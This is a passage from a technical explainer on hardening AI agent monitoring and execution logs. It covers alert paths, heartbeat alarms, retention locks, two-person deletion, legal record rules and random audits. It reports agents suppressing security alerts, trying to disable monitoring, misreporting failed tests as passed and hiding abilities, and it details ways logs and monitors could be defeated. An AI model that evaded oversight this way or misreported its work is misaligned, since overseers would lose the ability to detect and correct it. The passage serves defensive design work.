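After the two incidents, OpenAI updated Auto-Review, a check it requires for all internal use of Codex, to block attempts to disable monitoring. Help Net Security quotes the company as saying that the reviewer now has specific instructions on this, which suggests that it is a trained model. Such a reviewer may detect attempts that no written rule covers. But Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so it is better as an addition to a fixed restriction than as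 a replacement.

### A separate path for alerts

The Sol agent could suppress alerts to OpenAI's security team, and an instruction about Slack gave it a reason to do so. An organisation can avoid both problems by sending alerts from the machine that runs the monitor, through an account that no agent can use. The list of recipients should be on that machine too. The agent's machine then only supplies records for the monitor to examine. Nobody should need to mention alerts when telling an agent which messages it may send.

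OpenAI's API lets customers direct alerts to a system they operate. Customers should keep that system separate from the agent, because an agent that managed it could stop the alerts after they arrived.

An alert also has to reach someone in time. OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. An agent making one tool call every two seconds could make up to 900 more calls in that time. This delay may be acceptable when the monitor is a trained model that has to read a long conversation, but a fixed rule, such as one that detects a rejected change to the settings, can send its alert immediately.

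People may also fail to respond to alerts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, including an alert from a cybersecurity monitoring tool on 27 June. An alerting system should therefore require an acknowledgement. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert within, say, 15 minutes, the system can contact a second person, and if there is still no acknowledgement after an hour, it can pause the agent.

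### An alarm on silence

A monitor that has stopped working sends no alerts, so it looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. Each monitor should therefore send a regular signal to a program on another machine, and that program should raise an alarm if the signals stop.

Suppose the monitor sends a signal every 60 seconds and the network loses one signal in 1,000, each independently of the others. The chance of losing a given run of three is

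0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion.

There are 525,600 minutes in a year, which gives the following rates of false alarms for one monitor:

| Alarm sounds after | Chance of losing a given run | False alarms | Longest wait for a real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missed signal | 1 in 1,000 | About 526 a year | 1 minute |
| 2 missed signals | 1 in a million | About one every two years | 2 minutes |
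| 3 missed signals | 1 in a billion | About one every 1,900 years | 3 minutes |

Waiting for three signals therefore almost eliminates false alarms, but it takes three minutes instead of one. In three minutes, the virtual machine in the running example would produce 360,000 log entries.

The one-in-a-billion figure doesn't hold when a shared network failure blocks several signals in a row. Suppose the network also fails completely for five minutes once a month. Each failure blocks five consecutive signals, so the alarm sounds 12 times a year instead of once in 1,900 years. These failures block only 60 of the year's 525,600 signals, far fewer than the independent losses do. The average loss rate hardly matters here because a failure that blocks one signal will probably block the next two. If 1,000 monitors share the network, each failure sets off 1,000 alarms.

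A second path, such as a mobile connection, helps if it does not depend on the same equipment or power supply. The alarm program can also check for a signal from another device on the same network. If both signals stop, the network has probably failed, and staff can receive one alarm for the whole network instead of 1,000. They should still investigate, because an agent might have caused the failure or worked unmonitored during it.

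Each signal should carry a counter and an authentication code, as writes to a drive's Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) do, and the key should be stored where the agent cannot access it. A program then cannot stop the monitor and send copies of old signals in its place.

Even a genuine signal shows only that one program is running. In the Sol incident, the monitor continued to record findings while nobody received alerts, so its signal would have continued too. A better test would cover the whole path from recording to delivery. Every hour, the host could create a harmless test event that the monitor should flag, and a program at the receiving end could check that the alert arrives. If it does not, recording, examination or delivery has failed. This test could take an hour to reveal a failure, so the one-minute signal is still needed.

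### Refusing to run without monitoring

After an alarm, the agent can keep working until someone responds. A stricter design lets the agent run only while monitoring works. OpenAI is moving in this direction, with plans to require a monitoring safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a similar decision made by people. After a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, the company paused access until it had added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

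The 60-second signal can enforce this rule if the monitor also sends it to the physical host. The host starts the virtual machine only after receiving a valid signal, and pauses it after three missed signals. Pausing a virtual machine preserves its memory, so the agent can later continue where it stopped. The program that pauses the machine needs only a clock, a key and a fixed rule.

If the network failed for five minutes once a month, the agent would lose about three minutes of running time each month, or 36 minutes a year. Monitor failures could stop the agent for longer, since a monitor that works 99.9% of the time is out of service for almost nine hours a year. If either of two such monitors could keep the agent running and they failed independently, both would be out of service at once for only about 32 seconds a year. But an agent that gained control of either monitor could keep itself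 running, so both need full protection.

A sudden pause can itself do damage, for instance if the agent is halfway through moving a database. The host should pause the agent but leave the database running, and the agent should make large changes in steps that the database can complete or cancel without the agent. If an agent controls equipment that needs continuous control, a simpler program or a person has to be ready to take over.

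A more serious objection is that the rule makes a broken monitor an obstacle to the agent's task. The Sol agent suppressed the alerts after its monitor stalled, and an agent that cannot continue without a working monitor has even more reason to interfere with it. An organisation should therefore move the settings, the alert path and the pausing program out of the agent's reach before it introduces the rule. It should also give the agent an approved way to report a stalled monitor, but no power to repair or reconfigure the monitor.

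People will sometimes want an agent to continue after an alert. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* explains that users can sometimes allow paused work to continue, but the monitoring remains active and can pause the work again. An organisation can apply the same rule internally, so that permission to continue never includes permission to turn off monitoring. If the monitor needs repair, either a person or an agent watched by a second monitor should do it.

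## Allowing legitimate deletion and updates

People sometimes have to change protected systems other than monitors. Logs fill up storage, people may have a legal right to get their data erased, and companies have to replace faulty models and outdated rules. A write restriction with no exceptions would eventually stop the system or cause its owner to break the law. But every exception gives somebody the authority to change protected data, and the restriction fails if the agent can obtain that authority.

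### How much storage a log needs

The log in the running example grows by about 88 gigabytes a day, so keeping it for six months takes about 16 terabytes before compression. The general rule is

storage needed = bytes per day × days kept.

| Time kept | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.7 terabytes | 2.7 petabytes |
| Six months | 16 terabytes | 16 petabytes |
| One year | 32 terabytes | 32 petabytes |
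| Six years | 194 terabytes | 194 petabytes |

A 20-terabyte hard drive can hold six months of one machine's log. If the storage device then deletes the oldest day's entries each time it adds a new day's, the log stops growing. Without deletion, the drive fills after 226 days, and either the logging or the agent has to stop.

Automatic deletion by age is the safest exception because nobody has to issue a command, but it depends on the storage device's clock. If an agent could move that clock forward by six months, every entry would be old enough to delete, so the device must get the time from a source the agent cannot influence.

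An agent can also fill the storage before the old entries expire. With 16 of the 20 terabytes in use, an agent that produced entries at ten times the usual rate would fill the rest in about five days. The HardLog paper suggests limiting each program's entries, which reduces this risk. An alert when the log grows unusually fast also reduces it.

### Retention locks

Retention locks differ mainly in whether an administrator can lift them before the set date. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers both kinds in its cloud storage service, S3. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* calls the kind that can be lifted early governance mode and the other kind compliance mode.

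In *governance mode*, only users with a special permission can delete a locked file or change its lock. Their request must include a line confirming that they intend to bypass the lock. AWS's web console adds this line by default, so a permitted user who deletes a file there may not notice that it was locked.

In *compliance mode*, nobody can delete the file or shorten the lock, not even the root user, the login with the most authority over an AWS account. The only way to remove the data early is to delete the whole account. A company should therefore store execution logs in a separate account that the agent's administrators do not control.

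Compliance mode also makes mistakes permanent. Anyone with permission to set a lock's date can also extend it. An agent with this permission could lock worthless files for decades, and the company would have to keep paying to store them. AWS lets customers set a maximum period to prevent this and suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

Sometimes nobody knows in advance how long to keep a file. A *legal hold* suits an investigation because it blocks deletion until someone removes the hold, but any user with the right permission can do so. An *event hold* starts the retention period when something ends. For example, if the period is six months, a company could release the hold when an agent's project finished, and AWS would keep the log for another six months.

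S3 object locks protect a particular version of a file rather than its name. If a program writes a new file under the same name, S3 adds it as the latest version and keeps the locked one. If a program sends an ordinary deletion request, S3 reports success and adds a marker that hides the file, but keeps the locked version. An investigator who opens only the latest version could find an altered log or none at all. The log machine should record each version's identifier so that investigators can request the original.

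### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the storage system first hides the data and erases them only after a waiting period, during which people can cancel the request. Railway's 48-hour delay works this way, but logs need a longer one:

delay > time between checks + time needed to respond.

If staff compare the log with the witness's record once a week and need up to three days to respond, the delay should be longer than ten days. A 30-day delay would take up to 2.7 terabytes of extra storage in the running example.

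The system should have no command for immediate deletion, and it should alert someone outside the agent's control whenever a waiting period begins. A request to shorten the waiting period should take effect only after the full existing period has passed. Otherwise, an agent with an administrator's credentials could set the waiting period to zero and then delete the data.

### Approval by two people

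HardLog's device accepts a deletion command only from an administrator who holds the right key. Requiring a second person with a separate key means that one stolen key is not enough. NIST's control AU-9 includes an optional enhancement of this kind, which requires two people to authorise the deletion of audit information. The procedure could work like this:

1. Someone submits a request that specifies the exact entries to delete and the reason.
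2. The storage system calculates which sessions, dates and investigations the deletion would affect.
3. Two people, neither of whom made the request, each review this description on their own device and sign it with their own key.
4. The system checks that the signatures come from two different people and cover the same request.
5. It records the request and both signatures in the log, and then deletes the entries.

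The approvers need separate devices because an agent that controlled a shared computer could show them one request and have them sign another. Adding an approver or replacing a lost key must also require two signatures. Otherwise, an agent with one administrator's credentials could create a second approver.

Requiring two signatures does little good if the signers don't read the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including reports of weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The user's role as reviewer was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request for approval did not make clear what the command would do. The reports do not show how often people approve carelessly, because people mostly report what goes wrong. They do suggest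 asking for approval rarely and describing the effect instead of the command. For example, "Delete all 40 sessions from 3 May, including one under investigation" is easier to judge than a line of code.

The second approver must also decide independently of the first. An approver who signs whatever a colleague has signed protects only against a stolen key.

### Destroying an encryption key

A company cannot delete old data from write-once storage, but it can make the data unreadable by encrypting it before storage and later destroying the key. This also works for backups, since every copy needs the same key. If the log's hashes cover the encrypted entries, the hashes still match after the key is destroyed, so an auditor can confirm that nobody removed or changed an entry.

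Each key can cover one day, one session or one person. If each person has a key, destroying one customer's key erases their data and leaves the rest readable. A million keys of 32 bytes each take only 32 megabytes. But the logging program has to identify whose data an entry contains, which is difficult when a name appears in the middle of a command's output. A key for each session is simpler, but destroying it makes the whole session unreadable.

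The keys have to be in storage that allows deletion, which makes that storage the most attractive target. An agent that destroyed one 32-byte key could make a day's 88 gigabytes of data unreadable, even if the data were locked in compliance mode. Conversely, if a copy of the key remains in a backup, the data are still readable after the original key is deleted. Key storage therefore needs to hold few copies of each key and require a short delay and approval by two people before destroying one.

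| Method | If the agent holds one administrator's credentials | If people approve without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lock that an administrator can lift | It can delete the data at once, if the credentials include the bypass permission | The data are lost |
| Lock that nobody can lift | It cannot delete locked data, but may be able to weaken the settings for new data or delete the account | Nobody can approve an early deletion, but a badly chosen date stays in force |
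| Delayed deletion | The data survive until the delay ends, if the credentials cannot shorten it | The deletion goes ahead, as it also does if nobody responds |
| Approval by two people | It lacks the second signature, unless it can add an approver | The data are lost |
| Key destruction alone | It can make every copy unreadable at once | The data are lost |

The best default for execution logs is a lock that nobody can lift during the minimum retention period, followed by automatic deletion. People then need to approve only unusual requests, such as erasing one customer's data early.

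### Replacing models and rules

A company can update a model or a set of monitoring rules without overwriting anything. It stores the new version beside the old one, then changes a short setting that determines which version is in use. The old version stays locked until staff are confident in the new one. Control over updates then depends mainly on who can change this setting, so the setting needs the same signatures and increasing version numbers that protect weights and monitoring settings.

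Retired weights can stay locked for a fixed period in case an investigator needs to reproduce what the model did. Each version of the model in the running example takes up 2 terabytes, so a company that released one a month and kept each for a year after release would need about 24 terabytes of storage.

### Staged writes and snapshots

An agent's ordinary working files need a more flexible arrangement because the agent changes them constantly. YoloFS, a Linux file system built by Zhong and colleagues, saves the agent's changes separately and leaves the original files alone. The agent sees the changed versions but cannot commit them to the real files. At the end, the user reviews a list of the files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes or discards them.

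YoloFS keeps a table in memory that links each file's path to a new version, to an original file or to nothing. To delete a file, it links the path to nothing. To rename a file, it links the new path to the original contents, so it doesn't have to copy even a very large file. An append-only journal records each change to the table.

After every command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. The agent receives a summary of the command's file changes and can return to an earlier snapshot if something went wrong. The journal keeps the abandoned steps, so the user can still review them.

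YoloFS checks access to sensitive files in advance because reading a password can't be undone. For each path, the user can allow access, forbid it, allow only reading, or require a request for every access or every write. These rules apply no matter which command tries to open the file.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a code checker also deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including the deletion of a source directory during deployment. The original files were still intact, however, and the user could have rejected the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, where it asked the user first.

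This is good evidence that agents can correct more of their mistakes when they see the effects of a command. But the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. An automatic program also replaced the user, so the tests do not show whether a person would have caught the three mistakes the agent missed.

Another 112 tasks covered routine operations such as copying, moving and deleting files.

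| Agent | Tasks completed | Average user decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of decisions Claude Code users had to make, without preventing the agent from doing its work. Codex did equally well by running commands in a sandbox and asking the user only when a command had to run outside it. YoloFS also added very little delay. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

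YoloFS protects local files and was not designed for databases or cloud services, so it would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion. It also relies on the kernel of the machine where the agent works, which the agent in the running example could probably change. For such an agent, the physical host can take snapshots of the virtual machine's whole disk, but these show each command's effect less clearly.

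YoloFS also cannot replace an execution log, because it clears the saved changes and the journal when the user discards a session. This removes evidence of what the agent tried to do. A log machine should already have its own copy of that evidence.

### Legal duties to keep records

The EU AI Act has logging rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent like the one in the running example would usually not be high-risk.

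The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that the logs help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Organisations that use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, sets the same minimum for providers, which develop these systems or have them developed.

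These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The AI Act does not specify write-once storage for these logs. It also does not require a record of every system call, so a much smaller log of the system's inputs, decisions and actions may be enough. The same 2026 regulation allows the EU's AI Office to order the companies it supervises to keep data it needs to check compliance. Automatic deletion therefore needs a way, such as a legal hold, to exempt particular records.

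US securities law is more specific about storage. Rule 17a-4(f) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. It covers an agent's records if they are among those the firm has to keep, such as orders or messages to customers. Many of these records have to last three or six years. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms can choose between two methods:

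- **Write-once storage:** Nobody can rewrite or erase the record during the required period.
- **Audit trail:** People can change or delete the record, but the system must log every change with its time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and must be able to recreate the original.

AWS says that the consulting firm Cohasset Associates has assessed its locks for use under this rule. The audit trail makes corrections easier, but it protects the record only if the agent cannot change the trail or the saved originals, so both must be write-restricted too. Write-once storage is usually simpler for an agent's execution log.

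### Legal duties to erase personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or held it only with consent that the person has since withdrawn. The company must act without undue delay and normally has to reply to a request within a month. The GDPR has no exception for data kept on storage that doesn't allow deletion.

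Agents' logs often contain personal data, sometimes because the law requires it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 requires the log to include the input data that produced a match and the identities of the people who checked the result.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure, however, does not apply where EU or national law requires the company to keep the data. The most natural reading is that an erasure request does not override the six-month minimum for entries that the AI Act requires. The datenschutz-notizen blog post *AI logging under the EU AI Act* also treats six months as a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep logs. No court can have settled the question, because the logging duties do not apply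 before December 2027.

After the minimum period, the company needs another reason to keep personal data, such as a legal claim. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law, so a broker-dealer subject to both the GDPR and Rule 17a-4 cannot refuse erasure just by citing the US rule. It may have other grounds, such as still needing the data for their original purpose.

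Most of these conflicts are easier to avoid than to resolve. The logging program can record a customer number instead of a name and address, and leave out message text that investigators are unlikely to need. It can encrypt any remaining personal data with a separate key for each customer. The lock should last only as long as the law or a likely investigation requires. During a six-year lock in compliance mode, the only way to erase a customer's data, short of deleting the account, is to destroy that customer's key.

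Suppose a customer asks for erasure two months after an agent handled her loan application. If the AI Act requires the company to keep the log entry, the company can explain this to her, limit who may read the entry, and schedule her encryption key to be destroyed when the six-month retention period ends. If no law or claim requires the entry, two people can approve destroying the key after checking that this affects only her data, and a waiting period of a few days gives them time to catch a mistake. The log should record the deletion by request number, without her name. The GDPR does not mention key destruction, so the company should get legal advice on whether it counts as erasure before relying on storage that allows no other kind of deletion.

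## Testing the protection and judging what it proves

A sound design can still fail, for example because someone attached a disk with the wrong setting. Tests on the real equipment can find such mistakes. Storage tests cannot show that a record is true or that anyone will read it, so trusting a protected record also requires a separate argument about such points.

### Five acceptance tests

These five acceptance tests check the system before its owner relies on it, using made-up records on the real equipment. They are in order because counting entries is of little use while the agent can still delete them.

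| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try to change and delete a stored record with the agent's highest privileges | The storage refuses, and another machine reads the record unchanged | The record has changed or gone, or only the agent's own machine refused |
| 2. Compare the number of entries from two independent sources | The counts agree, or staff can account for every difference | A difference that nobody can explain |
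| 3. Cut the power and, separately, fill the storage | Every entry that the storage had confirmed is still there, and full storage refuses new entries and sends an alert | Confirmed entries are missing, or new entries have replaced old ones |
| 4. Restore a copy on another machine and check its hashes | The copy matches the hash that the witness stored, and people can read it | The hashes differ, or a copy with a deliberate mistake also passes |
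| 5. Have an administrator change a setting | A new entry gives the old value, the new value, the time and the person, and the administrator cannot remove it | There is no entry, or it names only a shared account |

In the first test, the tester should also add an entry, which must succeed. A log machine that has lost its connection refuses every change, so it would pass a test that checked only for refusals. The message on the agent's machine is weak evidence of whether a write took effect, because some write blockers report success for writes they discard.

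The tester should then switch off the component that checks writes and try again. Writes should fail while it is off. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes how a flaw silently disabled the login check on a web application that a METR researcher had set up, which left the application open to the internet for several days instead of blocking access. A write restriction with a similar flaw would seem normal until somebody attempted a forbidden write.

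The power test has to cut power to the storage device as well as the agent's machine, since a device may confirm entries that are still only in its memory. If the device in the running example had confirmed entry 1,200,000 before the power failed, that entry and all earlier ones must be there after the restart. The test for full storage can use a small area set aside for it, since one gigabyte fills in about 16 minutes at the running example's rate.

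If the log is encrypted, the tester should also decrypt part of the restored copy, because matching hashes do not show that anyone still has the key.

A pass applies only to the configuration tested. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on companies that evaluate AI models, raises the case of an evaluator who discovers three months later that a setting was wrong. The evaluator can identify the affected runs only with a record of which version and configuration ran, who approved it and what changed. Acceptance tests need the same record, and staff should repeat them after every update to the firmware, the hypervisor or the logging software.

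### When two counts disagree

Suppose a network gateway outside the virtual machine counts 10,000 outgoing requests in a day, while the agent's log shows 9,940. The difference of 60 could have several explanations, some innocent and some serious.

| Explanation | Kind | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The network software repeated failed requests, and the log counts each request once | Innocent | The extra requests are identical to logged ones and follow them within seconds |
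| The two counts cover slightly different periods | Innocent | All the missing requests fall at the start or end of the day |
| Another program on the machine, such as an updater, sent them | Innocent | They go to known update servers, including when the agent is idle |
| The log leaves out requests that the other side refused | Innocent, but worth fixing | The gateway shows a refusal for each one |
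| The network lost log entries on the way to the log machine | Usually innocent | The entry numbers have gaps that coincide with a recorded network fault |
| A program that the agent started sent requests without logging them | Serious | The system-call log shows which program opened the connections |
| Somebody removed entries | Serious | The witness has stored a higher count or a different hash |
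| Somebody changed what the log records | Serious | The missing requests are all of one kind and begin after a change of settings |

Rough arithmetic can show whether an innocent explanation is plausible. At 10,000 requests a day, 60 requests arrive in about 8.6 minutes, so the difference would be explained by a log that closed nine minutes early or by one repeated request in every 166.

The totals alone can mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel out:

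difference in totals = requests missing from the log − log entries with no matching request.

Matching the records one by one can reveal problems that equal totals could hide. Investigators might find 75 requests that are missing from the log and 15 log entries for requests that never reached the gateway. If 48 of the 75 were repeats and 20 came from an updater, seven would remain unexplained and need a closer look. The 15 extra entries would need one too, because the program may have reused stored answers or the agent may have reported requests that it never made.

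If an organisation ignores any difference below 1%, an agent could send up to 100 unlogged requests a day without causing an alarm. It is safer to accept particular explanations, each with its own evidence. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), a study of random audits, recommends that quantities an agent can influence should never make its record look better. Under that rule, staff count a session with unexplained requests as a possible violation instead of dropping it from the statistics for lack of data.

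METR had a gap of this kind. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its API keys and used about $600,000 worth of free model credits over three weeks. METR told ITPro that its usage dashboard did not show all its users the requests that had exceeded rate limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* adds that the theft was hard to distinguish from METR's own heavy use of models. The attackers were human, but an agent's unlogged requests could be equally hard to spot in heavy traffic.

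### The argument for trusting a protected record

Even if every test passes and every count agrees, an investigator who relies on a protected record is assuming five things:

1. The record describes the event truthfully.
2. The entry left the agent's reach in time.
3. No command available to the agent undoes the protection.
4. Nobody with authority deletes the record on the agent's behalf.
5. Someone examines the record.

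All five premises have to be true for the argument to hold. If each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is at least 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%, whether or not they are independent. If one is only 50% likely, the chance that all five are true is at most 50%, so effort is best spent on the weakest premise.

Reviewers test a safety case by looking for an objection to each of its claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) does this for Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims. One objection is "Oversight is assumed, not evidenced." The same objection applies to any organisation that protects its logs and assumes, without evidence, that they are accurate and that someone reads them.

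### A false entry, perfectly preserved

Write protection can work perfectly and still preserve a false entry. Suppose an agent tests a program, three of the tests fail, and the agent reports that they all passed. The log machine stores the report within milliseconds, the report's hash matches, the witness confirms the log's length, and a retention lock keeps the entry for six years.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied agents that cheated on coding tasks by passing the tests without following the specification. The agents could not tamper with their logs, but 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant.

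The preserved entry is still useful, because it proves that the agent made the claim at that time, and the agent cannot replace it later with a better one. To show that the claim is false, an investigator needs records from other points:

| Where the record comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent claimed that all the tests had passed |
| The gateway between the model and the harness | The model asked to run the tests |
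| A separate machine that ran the tests | Three tests failed |
| The system that stores the code | Which version the machine tested |

The agent wrote only the report. To make a false report match the other records, it would also have to control the gateway, the test machine and the code storage. Recording at several points therefore helps only if the points are independent.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If a model can make every distinction that its evaluator makes, it can imitate a less capable model so exactly that the evaluator cannot tell the two apart by their behaviour. Only a flaw in the imitation or information the model does not control can reveal the difference, and a flaw does not prove that the model is hiding anything. The theorem is about hidden abilities rather than logs, but it also supports preferring records that the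 agent does not write.

When several agents share a task, separate records are necessary even if every agent is truthful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the planning is spread over many conversations, so no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. Each record should carry an identifier for the whole task so that investigators can combine the records.

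Independent records are much better at showing what an agent did than why. The agent's written reasoning may differ from the strategy it follows, and the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An investigator can rely on a protected transcript for what the model wrote, but should treat the model's explanations as claims to check.

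### Timing, commands and people with authority

An agent with root privileges could interfere with logging before an entry leaves its machine, and HardLog's threat model does not cover an attacker who controls the kernel from the start. A gateway that stores each of the model's replies before passing it on protects the record of a command, but not the record of its effects inside the virtual machine. For those effects, an investigator can rely on entries that left the machine before the agent interfered with the kernel, and any findings should state this limit.

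It is harder to be sure that no command undoes the protection, because nobody can list everything a complicated system might accept. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the METR and Redwood Research review that found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The two reviewers could read the company's internal code and the monitor's configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. An agent may lack some of this knowledge but could acquire much of it by working on the same code.

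However, the reviewers examined a large monitoring system that changed often. The premise is much more plausible for a log machine that accepts only "read" and "append", though its operating system or firmware may still contain a flaw.

An agent may also mislead people with authority or use their credentials. According to the review of DeepMind's safety case, even a model with little awareness of its situation can do harm if its environment gives it privileged accounts, leaked credentials or overly broad tools. A lock that nobody can lift removes this danger until the lock expires. After that, the log's protection depends on approval by two people and on the witness.

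None of this stops an owner with access to the building from destroying the evidence. A customer or regulator worried about the owner needs a full copy held by someone else.

### Whether anyone examines the record

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents produce actions faster than people can meaningfully review them. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks.

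Transect, an open-source tool from the AI Security Institute (AISI), can narrow the search by putting events, token use and subagent activity on one timeline and using language models to label what the agents were doing. Each label links to the passage behind it. AISI's *Transect* (2026) warns that the models' judgements can be wrong or misleading, so reviewers have to read those passages. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, makes the same point about the Hugging Face break-in, where investigators used other agents to search for harmful actions and acknowledged the limits of doing so.

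Automatic flags also create work. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 harmless sessions a day, people have 100 false alarms to review, which takes 25 hours a day at 15 minutes each. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models the same problem for regulators and finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence. When people have to review every flag, a monitor's false alarm rate matters as much as its ability to detect violations.

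If the retention period is long enough, staff can still read a protected record months later, when a customer complains or a better search tool appears. This helps investigations but does little to prevent harm, because prevention requires someone to notice the problem in time.

The tools that people use to read records also need protection. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, METR, 6 October 2026) recommends treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning, actions and other outputs as untrusted input whenever the agent might be an adversary. It also recommends treating the systems that record and display them as "security-critical infrastructure". Rein writes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. But that evidence helps only if the agent cannot subvert the systems that collect and show it.

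It makes sense to extend the write restriction to the log viewer, because a reviewer is no better off with an entry the viewer fails to display than with a deleted one. The viewer also processes text that the agent chose, often while running with a reviewer's access to many other records. It should therefore have read-only permission, hold no administrator credentials for the log machine, and treat everything in a transcript only as text to display. Testers can check the viewer by comparing what it shows with the stored entries. A language model that searches transcripts reads the same untrusted text, so it should not be able to change or dismiss records on its own.

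METR's own tools had such a weakness. METR (2026) reported that outsiders had probed its public systems in May and had tried and failed to access internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this endpoint was part of METR's public transcript viewer, and a bug in it could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR took the interface offline. The flaw risked disclosing data rather than altering it, but it shows that a tool for reading records can give access to more than its owner intended.

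### Random audits and concealment

Staff can't read every session, so an organisation may audit a random sample. If it audits 5% of sessions, it has a 5% chance of catching a violation that occurs in just one session. If an agent breaks the rules in 50 sessions, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, as long as the evidence still exists.

The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden ask whether such audits can also deter violations in their working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* summarises their model, in which a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent takes either an authorised or an unauthorised path, and it can spend effort making a violation harder to detect.

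More frequent audits deter some agents in the model. Those that still break the rules have a stronger reason to hide it, so a fall in detected violations does not prove that violations have fallen. Infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn in advance which actions the provider will audit, and the provider can make the penalty in the agent's objective large enough.

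A simplified calculation, which is not Gans and Holden's own, shows why the evidence matters so much. Let g be what the agent gains from a violation, p the chance of an audit, s the chance that the evidence survives and F the penalty. A violation does not pay if

p × s × F > g.

If the chance of an audit is 5% and the evidence always survives, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain to deter misconduct. If the evidence survives one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than 200 times the gain, and if it never survives, no penalty is large enough. A write restriction keeps the chance that evidence survives high for events that reach the log.

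The formula also shows why audits can encourage concealment. Suppose that F is 10g and the evidence always survives. At p = 5%, the expected penalty is 0.5g, so the agent gains from the violation, and hiding half of the evidence would reduce the expected penalty by 0.25g. At p = 8%, the expected penalty is 0.8g. The agent still gains from the violation, but hiding half of the evidence now reduces the expected penalty by 0.4g.

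Gans and Holden's prediction rests on assumptions about how agents weigh gains and penalties, and their paper includes no experiment on deployed agents. Some experiments give reason for caution. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a threat of review deterred one of the main models tested from cheating, whereas a plainly stated rule stopped all of them. Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested 12 language models as purchasing assistants and found that naming a penalty can lead a model to treat a legal duty as a calculation that favours breaking it. Neither experiment tests the theory directly, because describing a penalty to a model is different from building one into its objective.

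The model also applies to tasks that cannot be completed. If an agent gets credit only for finishing, and losing that credit is the worst that can happen, it may find an unauthorised attempt more attractive than stopping. Gans and Holden discuss giving credit for stopping or for disclosing a problem.

Zhu and colleagues study the condition that the agent must not know which actions will face an audit. Auditors normally estimate the rate of violations from the sample. If ε is the share of sessions they audit, μ₀ the rate of violations in unaudited sessions and μ₁ the rate in audited ones, the estimate is too low by

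(1 − ε)(μ₀ − μ₁).

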